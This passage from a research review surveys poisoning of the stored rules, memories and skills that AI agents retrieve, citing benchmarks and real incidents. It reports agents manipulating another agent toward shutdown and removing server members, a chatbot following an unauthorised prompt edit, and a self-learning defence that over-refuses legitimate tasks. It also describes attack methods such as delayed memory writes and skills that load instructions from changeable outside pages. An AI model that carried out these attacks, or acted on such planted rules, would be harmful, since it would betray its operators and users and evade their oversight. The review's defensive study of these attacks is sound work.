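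The debate design's results are hard to interpret. The design gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even without poisoning, and Korn's version differed from the original in ways that may have weakened it.

Korn also measured how much of CorruptRAG's advantage over a plain contradiction came from each of the two conditions. On the questions where the system retrieved both kinds of document, retrieval was equal, so any difference in success had to come from the text itself:

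$$\text{content effect} = \text{ASR}_{\text{CorruptRAG}}(Q_\cap) - \text{ASR}_{\text{plain}}(Q_\cap)$$

$Q_\cap$ is that shared set of questions. The retrieval effect is the rest of the total gap. For simple retrieval, the gap was 50.2 percentage points, of which 32.2 came from the content and 18.0 from retrieval. For the agentic design, content accounted for 30.2 of the 34.5 points. Making planted text harder to retrieve would therefore remove only part of the problem in these two designs. The model also has to get better at judging conflicting documents.

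Repeated searching helped against both kinds of document, but it didn't make the agent read critically. When CorruptRAG fooled the agentic design, 63% of the wrong answers repeated some of the planted document's persuasive language, compared with 34% for simple retrieval. Few answers from any design both gave the correct fact and noted that the sources disagreed. Questions with very short answers tended to be vulnerable in all four designs, while attacks failed more often on questions with longer answers in several parts.

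*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced RAG Security Bench, a wider but less detailed comparison of 13 attacks and 7 defences. Some attacks plant a false answer and others stop the system from answering, in some cases only when a trigger appears in the request. The benchmark tests six advanced frameworks, including systems that follow several search paths, decide how to retrieve according to the question, or alternate between retrieving and writing. Korn reports that planted texts kept working across these frameworks, but that systems built on Anthropic's Claude models resisted them markedly better than others. Even the best defences only partly reduced the attacks' effects.

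*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, likewise reports that most of the 13 attack methods tested on Natural Questions had a high success rate and sharply reduced accuracy. The results therefore don't depend on one unusually effective attack, though they do vary with the model and how the system uses what it retrieves.

### What carries over to value guidance

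All these experiments start with the planted text already in the store. The chance that a real system comes to harm has an extra factor:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{planted}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{planted}) \times P(\text{swayed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The experiments set the first factor to 1 and measure the other two. This is reasonable for a system that reads Wikipedia or the open web. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. They mention that an insider could do the same to a company's private database, but they did not test this. Lu and colleagues treat the question of whether a real system would give an attacker such access as outside the scope of their work.

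If only three members of staff can edit a policy store, the chance of an attacker gaining write access may be very small. A 90% success rate in an open database is therefore closer to an estimate of what happens after an attacker gains access than of the overall risk to that store. Stores that agents write for themselves are more exposed.

The retrieval condition may be easier to meet in a guidance store. If the system loads the whole store every time, as OpenClaw does with SOUL.md, the planted text always reaches the model. If the system searches the store, the planted entry has to outrank genuine rules, but Han and colleagues found that these are often poorly matched to the request. A planted rule worded for a particular kind of request could therefore face weaker competition than a planted fact does.

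The attacker must still predict what the requests will look like. PoisonedRAG's texts had no effect on questions they were not written for, and Topic-FlipRAG's effect shrank when it had to cover a whole topic. Both results fit the earlier point that a very general rule is hard to plant in a searched store. Requests to an airline's refund agent are much more predictable, and one false rule could affect them all, whereas PoisonedRAG needed five new texts for each answer it changed.

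Both obstacles that Chang and colleagues identified look weaker for an organisation's own rules. Facts about the world appear in many documents, so a false document has to compete with several true ones. A refund policy may be written down only once, so a planted version competes with one genuine entry, or with none if it has pushed that entry out of the results. A model's training also helps it recognise that Tim Cook doesn't run OpenAI, but is unlikely to include a particular airline's current refund terms. The recursive design's resistance may depend on comparing thousands of genuine passages, which a short policy manual can't supply.

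Korn's plain contradictions are probably the closest factual test of this situation. Korn intended them to represent outdated documents and conflicting policy versions as well as crude attacks. Simple retrieval gave the false answer in about half the cases where it retrieved such a passage, even though the correct evidence was usually available too. If the same is true of stored rules, an attacker would not need skillful wording, and an old policy that someone forgot to delete could do the same damage.

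A small store has the advantage that people can read it. In a manual of 120 rules, 100 new entries would be obvious, so it would be hard to recreate the conditions of the ToxicRAG test without anyone noticing. One altered entry would be much harder to spot. None of these studies tested whether a human reviewer would catch such a change in a curated store.

Researchers also need to measure success differently when an attack targets norms. Zou and colleagues chose questions with short factual answers so they could check whether the attacker's answer appeared in the response. A rule such as "ask for approval only when the customer requests it" has no single target answer. Researchers would instead have to measure how much the rule changes how often the system asks for approval across many requests, which is closer to what Gong and colleagues measured. Their correction matters here too, because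 a model's judgments may vary between runs without any attack, and researchers who ignored this could measure twice the real effect.

In the opinion studies, the planted documents were evidence about a debate, and the model could weigh them against other views, so even these studies can't show how much more or less influence the same text would have if the system presented it as a rule to follow.

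## What happens when the planted text is a rule or a value?

In early 2026, researchers observed an agent that adopted a document as its rules and an outsider who kept editing that document. This case is closer to tampering with value guidance than the opinion studies are.

### A constitution that an outsider could edit

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines and gave them email accounts, persistent memory and access to Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner who set it up, but other people could also talk to it. The agents could edit every file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

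The tenth case involved an agent named Ash, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner proposed writing a constitution with Ash for running the Discord server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing text files, where the researcher could still edit it.

The researcher then added "holidays" to the constitution, each with its own rules of conduct. One required Ash to try to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email meant to make it shut down. A second holiday let Ash send emails on request without permission. The researcher also added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, and Ash removed people from the server, including members of the research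 team. Without being told to, Ash also shared the link with other agents and explained the document to them. If those agents had adopted the constitution too, a single edit could have reached all of them.

The attacker needed only a chance to talk to the agent and edit rights to a document outside its workspace. The entry in Ash's memory was a link to that document, so it stayed the same when the document changed. An owner who reviewed the memory file or its git history would not have seen the changes.

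This is one case, so it gives no success rate. Shapira and colleagues describe their experiments as simple case studies, and they didn't run a comparison without the constitution. Ash might have done some of the same things without one, because agents in the same study also obeyed direct requests from people who weren't their owners, and Ash acted only after someone reminded it of the holiday or asked it to enforce the bans. Not every trick worked, since one agent refused a series of instructions disguised as official messages. The researchers think the holidays probably aroused less suspicion than plain rules would have, but they didn't test this.

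### Getting a planted instruction into memory

MPBench, the 3,240-case benchmark by Dash and colleagues, starts a step earlier than the fact-poisoning experiments, with hostile text in a web page, email, file or other content that an agent reads during a task. After the task, a separate model checks whether the agent's memory now contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, a user asks about something related, and the researchers check whether the planted entry affects the agent's response.

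The benchmark's headline attack success rate of 50.46% covers only the first of these checks, whether the agent saved the instruction. Saved instructions went on to affect the agent's behaviour in 41.05% of cases on average. Both figures are averages across two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's HERMES, whose results differed widely. In the table, "saved" is the share of attempts in which the instruction reached memory, and "acted on" is the share of saved instructions that affected the later session. OpenClaw doesn't turn finished tasks into skills, so the last class doesn't apply to it.

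| Attack class | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: acted on | HERMES: saved | HERMES: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Conditional command insertion | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False precedent insertion | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
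| Skill-procedure insertion | – | – | 58% | 62% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to design. HERMES saves information more readily and adds its saved memory to the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its saved memory only when the agent chooses to search it. These features of HERMES help an agent remember what its user wants, but they also make it easier to poison.

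Policy-conformant fact injection is the class most like a false refund rule. The planted text resembles ordinary policy or knowledge and contains no command. OpenClaw saved such text 8% of the time and HERMES 65%, so an agent's readiness to save text seems to matter most when nothing in the text looks like an attack.

Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. For email, Slack and web browsing, the hostile text arrived in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. Real systems may not provide that label or instruction. MPBench doesn't compare planted rules with planted facts.

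### Identity files and false preferences

OpenClaw's separate files allow a rough version of that comparison. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) distinguished the identity files, which include SOUL.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md, from the knowledge file, which holds what the agent has learned. They connected a live OpenClaw agent to real Gmail and Stripe accounts and tested 12 harmful outcomes, including leaks of private data and financial losses. They sent messages that led the agent to edit its own files, then triggered the harmful action in a later session.

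Averaged over four models, the agent took the harmful action in 24.6% of tests without poisoning, 64.3% with a poisoned identity file and 74.4% with a poisoned knowledge file. The rate was lower for identity files because the models made fewer of the requested changes to them, 84% on average compared with 97% for the knowledge file. When the researchers made sure the planted text was in place, the agent took the harmful action in an average of 80% of tests with either kind of file.

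This does not fully test values against facts. Wang and colleagues' example for identity files is a false trusted destination added to the owner's profile, which is closer to a false fact than to a changed value. The knowledge file also holds the owner's preferences.

Genuine guidance in the same store partly counteracted the planted text. Adding safety principles to AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on external systems, reduced the success rate of identity attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.4% to 49.2%, and that of knowledge attacks from 89.2% to 55.0%.

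An outsider can also fake a user's standing preferences. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who controls a document and wants the assistant to save a false memory about its user. Some of the false memories were about preferences, beliefs or the assistant's persona, and others were about how an agent should use its tools. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 about tool use. The researchers also tested whether the document affected the assistant's behaviour in later conversations, using a set-up where a separate program managed the memory. The assistant behaved as the attacker intended in 41.0% to 73.9% of the conversation tests, depending on the model. These memories misstate what the user wants, but they don't alter an organisation's policy or the principles that apply to every user.

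### Replacing a sensible policy with a worse one

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring changed rules. In each of its 1,016 cases, an agent has to choose between a response that is sensible given the context and one that the attacker wants. The attack success rates cover only questions where the agent gives the sensible response both with no memory and with a clean memory, which excludes mistakes it would have made anyway.

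The benchmark covers five kinds of tampering. On multiple-choice questions, the average success rate ranged from 35.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 84.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the agents answered in their own words, it ranged from 49.0% to 87.1%, and the same two models had the lowest and highest rates.

In the simplest kind of tampering, the attacker writes the bad policy straight into memory, as an insider could. This worked on between 20.4% and 90.6% of the multiple-choice questions, depending on the model. That range is probably the best available estimate of what one altered rule does once it is in the context, but it is too wide to summarize usefully with a single number.

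The other four kinds change what the agent learns from, and in three of them every record is genuine. The attacker may supply experiences from one narrow setting, influence which experiences the agent keeps, or change the order in which it processes them. When the experiences came from one narrow setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the sensible response 99.4% of the time within that setting but only 26.7% of the time outside it, because it applied a rule that was right in the original setting too widely. When the attacker influenced which experiences were kept, the same model gave the sensible response 28.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% when it could learn from all the available experiences.

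For some models, a bad rule that the agent had over-extended from experience was more effective than one that someone had written in. On multiple-choice questions, Claude Sonnet 5 followed the written rule 20.4% of the time and the over-extended one 46.9% of the time. GPT-5.6-Luna did the opposite, following them 83.0% and 62.0% of the time. The two kinds of tampering used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it does mean that checking each record for falsehoods can miss the problem. Pan and colleagues tried five defences on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the best one only cut the average attack success rate from 58.8% to 50.6%.

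The benchmark measures how susceptible an agent is once tampering has happened, not how often an attacker could control which experiences a real agent keeps or their order. All the tests use one general design, in which the agent turns its experiences into written policies.

### How far a planted instruction reaches

A planted rule does lasting harm only if the system keeps retrieving it as its memory grows. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed agents with five memory systems through 155 sequences of tasks, some as long as 60 sessions. In each run, the attacker planted one hostile instruction in one tool result and did nothing after that. The benchmark doesn't separate rules from facts, but its attacks target recurring behavior. In the opening example, an email misrepresents where a user wants invoices to go, and the agent applies the false preference to every later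 invoice.

With GPT-5.6-Luna and tasks from a single field of work, four of the five systems stored the instruction at least 97% of the time, but the agents acted on it in only 8% to 21% of later tasks. Much of this drop occurred at retrieval. A-MEM, which searches stored notes of each session, retrieved the planted text in 90% of later tasks. Graphiti, which stores whole episodes but retrieves short statements about how things are related, did so in 33%. Even when the text was retrieved, the agents acted on it at most about a quarter of the time.

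Planted text worked better when the attacker adapted it to the memory system, and agents then acted on it in 9% to 46% of later tasks. That range fell to 0% to 5% when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and the tasks came from several fields. Letta's rate, for example, was about 15% without those conversations and zero with them. Low rates per task can still add up, since Memora acted on the planted text at least once in 45% of its sequences.

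Crowding of this kind protects a busy personal assistant more than a short policy manual, and it does nothing for a file like SOUL.md.

### A defence that learned too broad a rule

Some guidance stores hold security rules that a system writes for itself. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, built one such system, known as SED. After each task, a judge model reads a record of what the agent did. If the judge finds it harmful, another model call turns the episode into a policy with six parts:

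$$p = (n, d, \sigma, D, R, h)$$

Each SED policy contains a name, a description of the weakness, the scope in which it applies, the warning signs, the responses to take, and a note on how the harm came about. When a new request arrives, SED compares it with the stored policies by cosine similarity and adds three of the closest to the system prompt, along with the more general policies above them. Le and colleagues tested SED on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that use tools. SED reduced the share of injections that succeeded from 49.0% to 0.42%, and the agent completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks both with and without it.

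Noor and Jiang (November 2026) showed in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* how an attacker can exploit this learning. The attacker in their study can't access the store directly and only hides an instruction in content the agent will read. In a simulated Slack workspace, the instruction told the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent did so, and SED's judge correctly classed the episode as harmful. SED then wrote a rule that treated membership changes in general as suspect, when the lesson should have been to ignore membership changes requested by untrusted content.

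The researchers then froze the memory and ran the agent ten times on five legitimate tasks that involved adding or inviting people. The agent was a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. It completed all 50 tasks with an ordinary SED memory, which included one unrelated attack, but only 18 of 50 when the poisoned episode was added. It still completed every unrelated task, and the original injection failed in all 60 trials. An operator who tracked only blocked attacks would have missed the drop in completed tasks.

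The figure of 18 out of 50 is less precise than it looks, because the agent had the same learned rules for all five tasks in a run, so the tasks weren't independent trials. In a second batch of ten runs, the agent completed 52% of the tasks. The firmer result is that, in the main comparison, the agent refused at least one legitimate task in all ten poisoned runs and in none of the clean runs. More poisoned episodes didn't broaden the rule further. Ordinary use afterwards raised the completion rate to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

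The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction, since otherwise SED has no harmful episode to learn from. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b obeyed, and its completion rate fell to 44% on tasks it could otherwise do reliably. Among the newer models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each ignored all 16 injections in their tests, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ignored all 16 in a banking test.

Noor and Jiang also made five failed attempts to corrupt the rules more directly. They tried to get the attacker's own text into a stored policy, to crowd out a useful policy with other entries, and to make SED merge its policies into an unsafe one. They also tested the judge with forged evidence, which it rejected in all ten cases, and with harmful actions split into innocent-looking steps, which it caught in all three cases. SED writes its policies in its own words as defensive rules, so the attacker's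 instruction was never stored. These are small tests of a single system, and none gave the attacker write access.

The same failure can occur without an attacker. The judge sometimes classed legitimate but sensitive actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, and SED then learned a restrictive rule from them. The researchers observed this but did not measure how often it happens. A reflection process that draws rules from recent cases is somewhat prone to this anyway. *OEP* (2026) models reflection using a score that rises with support from recent episodes and falls with a rule's complexity, which favours sweeping rules over carefully qualified ones.

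### Checking a rule before storing it

Noor and Jiang tested two remedies that act before SED stores a new rule. In the first, the model that writes the rule sees a matching legitimate example alongside the harmful episode. The second is an automatic check for overly broad rules. A model generates eight legitimate requests for the same sort of action, and the system tests whether the proposed rule would block them. It also checks whether the rule takes account of who made the request. If the rule is too broad, the system has it rewritten, up to twice, and confirms that the new version still catches the original attack.

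| Condition | Nemotron: legitimate tasks completed | gpt-oss-120b: legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned SED | 52% | 44% |
| With a matching example | 82% | 72% |
| With the broadness check | 88% | 60% |
| Clean SED | 100% | 100% |

Neither remedy let any injection through in 60 trials per condition. Which one did better depended on the agent, and the differences are too small to say which is better overall. The check's practical advantage is that nobody has to find a suitable example by hand. Of the 25 rules proposed in the Nemotron runs, 15 were already narrow enough, the check narrowed nine more, and one stayed too broad.

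Even correctly limited rules didn't always solve the problem. Sometimes the stored rule contained the right exception, and someone reading it would have found nothing wrong, but the agent still refused a legitimate request because it resembled the attack.

### Over-refusal or changed conduct?

The idea of the matching example comes from *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from PolicyBank's. Membrane is a separate guard model with a memory of past attacks. Each entry in the memory pairs the conditions for blocking a request with the conditions for allowing a harmless one that looks similar. The team used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, to test one attacker who could influence only the feedback that the guard learns from and another who could write entries directly into the memory.

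The attackers tried to make the guard refuse harmless requests in some tests and allow harmful ones in others. The table shows the results with poisoned entries added at a rate of 20%.

| Condition | Harmless requests refused, in the over-refusal test | Harmful requests allowed, in the jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Attacker influences the feedback | 15.4% | 2.5% |
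| Attacker writes to the store | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Attacker writes to the store, but unvetted entries count for less | 10.8% | 2.1% |

So even with write access, the attacker could triple the refusals but couldn't get more harmful requests through. In the last row, the system multiplied each unvetted entry's similarity score by 0.1, and the planted entries never reached the guard. Choi and colleagues didn't test an attacker who also knows the guard's prompt and writes misleading conditions for allowing requests, which might be the best way to make the guard more permissive. Even without poisoning, when the guard learned from a live stream of a new kind of attack, its refusals of harmless requests rose in 11 of 12 tests.

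Taken alone, SED and Membrane suggest that tampering with stored guidance mostly makes a system too cautious. That result probably reflects what these two stores are for. SED's entries are all defensive rules, so anything an attacker feeds in becomes another restriction. Membrane's guard treats its entries as background rather than as orders, and HarmBench consists of requests that a safety-trained model already has reason to refuse.

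In a general-purpose memory, such as OpenClaw's files or the memories that Pan and colleagues tested, an attacker can plant an instruction to do something as easily as an instruction to refuse it. Planted entries in these memories often changed what the agent did, mostly in decisions on which training gives little guidance, such as where to send a file or which procedure to follow. A store of refund terms or approval rules is more like these memories than like a list of known attacks, so its owner should expect tampering to change what the agent does as well as cause needless refusals.

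Most of the evidence that planted text changes an AI's behavior involves specific preferences, procedures and trusted contacts. Ash's is the only case in which someone rewrote a document of general norms, and it had no controls. None of these studies planted a changed principle, such as a different balance between a customer's interests and the company's, and then measured its effect on requests the attacker hadn't foreseen.

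## Has stored guidance been tampered with outside the laboratory?

Stored guidance has been tampered with outside the laboratory, although the public record is limited. Twice in 2025, someone at xAI changed the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok without approval. In 2026, Microsoft found 31 companies trying to plant lasting preferences in people's AI assistants. That same year, attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious instruction files to a marketplace for agents. Several other widely reported cases were demonstrations by researchers on live products.

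### The changes to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, which answers questions in public posts on the social network X, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that largely lacks evidence. It did so in response to unrelated questions, including ones about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service (Newsday, 2025). When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok replied about attacks on white farmers.

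xAI explained itself late the next day in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which xAI said violated its policies and values. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got around it. The company didn't name the person, explain the motive or publish the altered text. Newsday reports that an employee made the change.

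xAI announced three controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. It would also set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), the company restored the earlier prompt, and by 21 May Grok was answering questions about the alleged genocide from mainstream academic sources.

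*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) describes a similar incident in February, when a change to Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. Because users could read the prompt, they noticed the new line and complained, and xAI removed it.

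That episode is the best argument for publishing prompts, but the public copy has to match the one in use. In July 2025, two months after xAI announced its controls, Grok posted replies containing Nazi references. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI blaming an update to code that feeds the bot, so this seems to have been a mistake rather than tampering. But Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that xAI's explanation included prompt text missing from the published history, which xAI was updating by hand.

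Even a complete copy of the prompt would show only part of what shapes Grok's answers. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump were still softer in April than before the February change, although xAI said the prompt was the same. That may be because xAI had also adjusted the weights, which outsiders can't read.

The May change to Grok's prompt counts as tampering only if nobody with the authority to change the prompt had approved it, and the evidence for that is xAI's own statement. Outsiders could see that Grok's behaviour had changed, but they couldn't tell an unauthorised edit from an authorised one that the company later regretted.

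### What the Grok case says about retrieval

A system prompt, like SOUL.md, is loaded in full for every request rather than retrieved by search. The Grok case is therefore not evidence of whether a planted rule can outrank genuine ones in a search.

The incident is relevant to retrieved guidance because someone changed text stored outside the weights, the model followed it as its operator's instructions, and the model's public behaviour changed within hours. Text retrieved from a searched policy store works the same way once it is in the context. The store is also vulnerable in the same way, because someone has to be able to edit it, and a review process protects it only if nobody can bypass that process.

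The change might have been harder to notice in a searched store. Golbeck thought that someone had written in a fixed answer and accidentally made it appear far too often. If the same instruction had been one entry in a searched store, the system would probably have fetched it for questions about South Africa but not for the one about the dog show. Fewer people would have seen the result, and most of them would have been asking about a subject on which a slanted answer doesn't look like a fault. Nobody has tested this, but it follows from how similarity search works.

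### Companies that ask to be remembered

The clearest evidence of outsiders trying to plant standing preferences comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers named the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning" in February. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Besides the request for a summary of the page, the text includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

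Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the trend to freely available tools marketed as a way to get websites cited in AI answers.

The company needs only a click from the user, not access to the assistant or its memory. Unlike instructions hidden in a web page, the request arrives as though the user had typed it. Marking outside text as untrusted, as Dash and colleagues did, wouldn't help, because a system that labels text by where it enters would label this request as the user's own. Once stored, the company's claim looks like something the user wanted. This is authority laundering, in which a system treats a stored claim as having more authority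 than its source had.

Microsoft has much stronger evidence that companies tried to tamper with assistants' memories than that they succeeded. It showed that the method can work by getting a made-up website listed as a trusted source in an assistant's saved memories. But it gives no success rate for the 50 real prompts, and doesn't report how many people clicked, how many memories changed or whether any assistant went on to recommend one of the companies. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had previously reported in Copilot, its own assistant. The stories in its report about a finance chief choosing the wrong supplier and a business losing its reserves are hypothetical.

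A preference for one supplier is a small piece of value guidance, but it can affect more than the advertiser intended. Microsoft points out that many of these sites also carry comments and forum posts. An assistant that has learned to trust the site may also trust what strangers write there.

### A skill that changed after review

The June 2026 case was a demonstration, but it involved a public marketplace and real users. A skill is a bundle of instructions that an agent loads into its context. According to The Hacker News (2026), an agent gives a skill roughly the same authority as a user's prompt. The security firm AIR wrote a skill that helped people design a web page for their brand. Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR described the test in the firm's report, *The Story of Skills*, on 22 June.

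AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace on GitHub that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which users give to show approval. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it benefited from the marketplace's good reputation. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. The skill passed every security scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and Nvidia.

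The scanners examined only the files in the package, which contained nothing malicious. The skill sent the agent to an outside web page that AIR controlled for part of its instructions. At first that page led to the genuine documentation for a Google design tool. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used the addresses to count the agents it had reached.

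AIR puts that number at about 26,000. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* advises scepticism, because nobody else has confirmed the figure and AIR was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills. The evidence for the method is stronger than the evidence for the figure. Three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had got past several of the same scanners, and The Next Web reports that real attackers had kept their harmful instructions on outside pages for months.

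Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the submission and the file on GitHub and found the skill still publicly available in September. Reading it closely would probably not have revealed the problem. Hoppe judged that the instructions were what a competent author would write for a new tool, and the only thing wrong was that the web address belonged to AIR, not Google.

The same weakness let a researcher rewrite Ash's constitution. An organisation has this problem whenever an entry in its guidance store refers the model to a live page, because pinning the entry's version would not stop the page from changing. The arrangement seems to be common. AIR told SiliconANGLE that more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations between them, took instructions from unverified outside sources, though this count again comes from a firm that sells protection.

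### Malicious skills from real attackers

Criminals were using skill marketplaces before AIR's test. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has collected early findings about ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Koi Security documented 341 malicious skills there. Bitdefender found harmful payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks, and Trend Micro confirmed that some skills spread malware that steals data from Macs.

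*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, found a lower rate. It checked 3,984 skills from major marketplaces and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, or about 2% if each came from a different skill. Several of the malicious skills were still available when the survey was published. The two rates are hard to compare because Bitdefender looked at one platform in its first weeks, and the researchers may also have counted different things as malicious.

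These were real attacks through stored instructions, and agents followed text that their owners had installed without knowing what it did. But the attackers mostly wanted to run malware or steal data, and they changed the agent's behavior to do that. The same is true of a case from October. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how agents will read anything they find in an AGENTS.md file, which is also where OpenClaw keeps an agent's operating rules. An attacker who can get a skill installed could instead use it to plant a false approval rule, which would leave malware scanners even less to find.

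### Demonstrations on Gemini and Amazon Bedrock

Researchers have also planted text in the memories of major commercial products. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger explains how a document planted false information in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini. Gemini generally doesn't use certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted content, but Rehberger got around this by delaying the step that wrote to memory. Unit 42 showed that text read by an agent built with Amazon Bedrock Agents can cause malicious behaviour that persists into later sessions.

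*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, one of them by poisoning an agent's memory. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a stored "fact" that an agent relies on weeks later in unrelated tasks. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still described memory poisoning as something researchers were warning about.

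Headlines don't always distinguish tests from attacks. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry titled *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), but it describes Rehberger's demonstration. Counting such entries as attacks would overstate the number of attacks.

### How much goes unnoticed

The opposite error, missing real cases, is probably larger, but nobody knows by how much. People discovered the Grok change in May because the bot talked about South Africa to people who had asked about baseball. They discovered the February change because they could read the prompt. Microsoft found its 50 prompts by searching for them in email traffic, and its count would miss any link that people clicked on a website if the link never appeared in that traffic. People learned of AIR's test because AIR announced it.

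Many guidance stores can't be checked in the ways that led to these discoveries. A company's internal policy store is usually private, so the public can't read it as users read Grok's prompt. The company might also correct an altered rule without disclosing it, or never notice the change. Estimating the rate of tampering from published cases would therefore require knowing what share of tampering people notice and what share of that they disclose, and none of these sources estimates either.

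None of the cases here involves someone trying to change an organisation's decisions by altering the policy store its AI searches. Such attacks may be rare, perhaps because few outsiders can edit those stores and malware pays better, or they may be hard to detect. If someone changed the airline's refund rule to cover voluntary cancellations, every customer who benefited would have a reason to keep quiet, and the airline might notice only a modest rise in refunds.

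## Can the model itself tell genuine guidance from planted guidance?

If nobody at the airline notices that the refund rule has changed, the model that reads the rule is the last safeguard. It is a weak one, because a rule's wording may not show who wrote it or whether they had the authority. Models do catch planted text that demands something plainly harmful or resembles a familiar attack, but a false rule that looks sensible has neither of these warning signs.

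### Obeying and distrusting the same text

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* repeats the usual advice to treat external content as untrusted data. That advice suits a store of facts, but the owner of a guidance store wants the model to obey what it retrieves. The developer therefore has to tell the model to follow the store, and that instruction applies to any entry the model retrieves, including planted ones.

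### How OpenAI ranks instructions

Developers try to manage this conflict by ranking the sources of instructions. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to respect an "instruction hierarchy", so that a command in a web page can't override the operator. OpenAI put a similar ranking in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The first version, also from 2024, ranked the platform highest, followed by the developer, the user and then tools, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

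The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has six levels of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules, which OpenAI can vary between products, are next, followed by instructions from developers (the businesses that build on the model), instructions from users, and guidelines, which context alone can override. The lowest level, which has no authority, covers the model's own earlier messages, tool output, and quoted or untrusted text. The model must treat any instructions in this material as information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described this ranking as the core of the document in March 2026. OpenAI updated the spec in August, but the main changes it lists in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as relationships with teenage users.

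Retrieved guidance has no authority level of its own, so its authority depends on how the software delivers it. RAG-Pref and SED write what they retrieve into the system prompt, where it would normally carry the developer's authority under OpenAI's scheme. PolicyBank's agent gets its policies from a tool, so by default they would have no authority. A developer can delegate authority to them by telling the model, in unquoted text, to follow what the tool returns.

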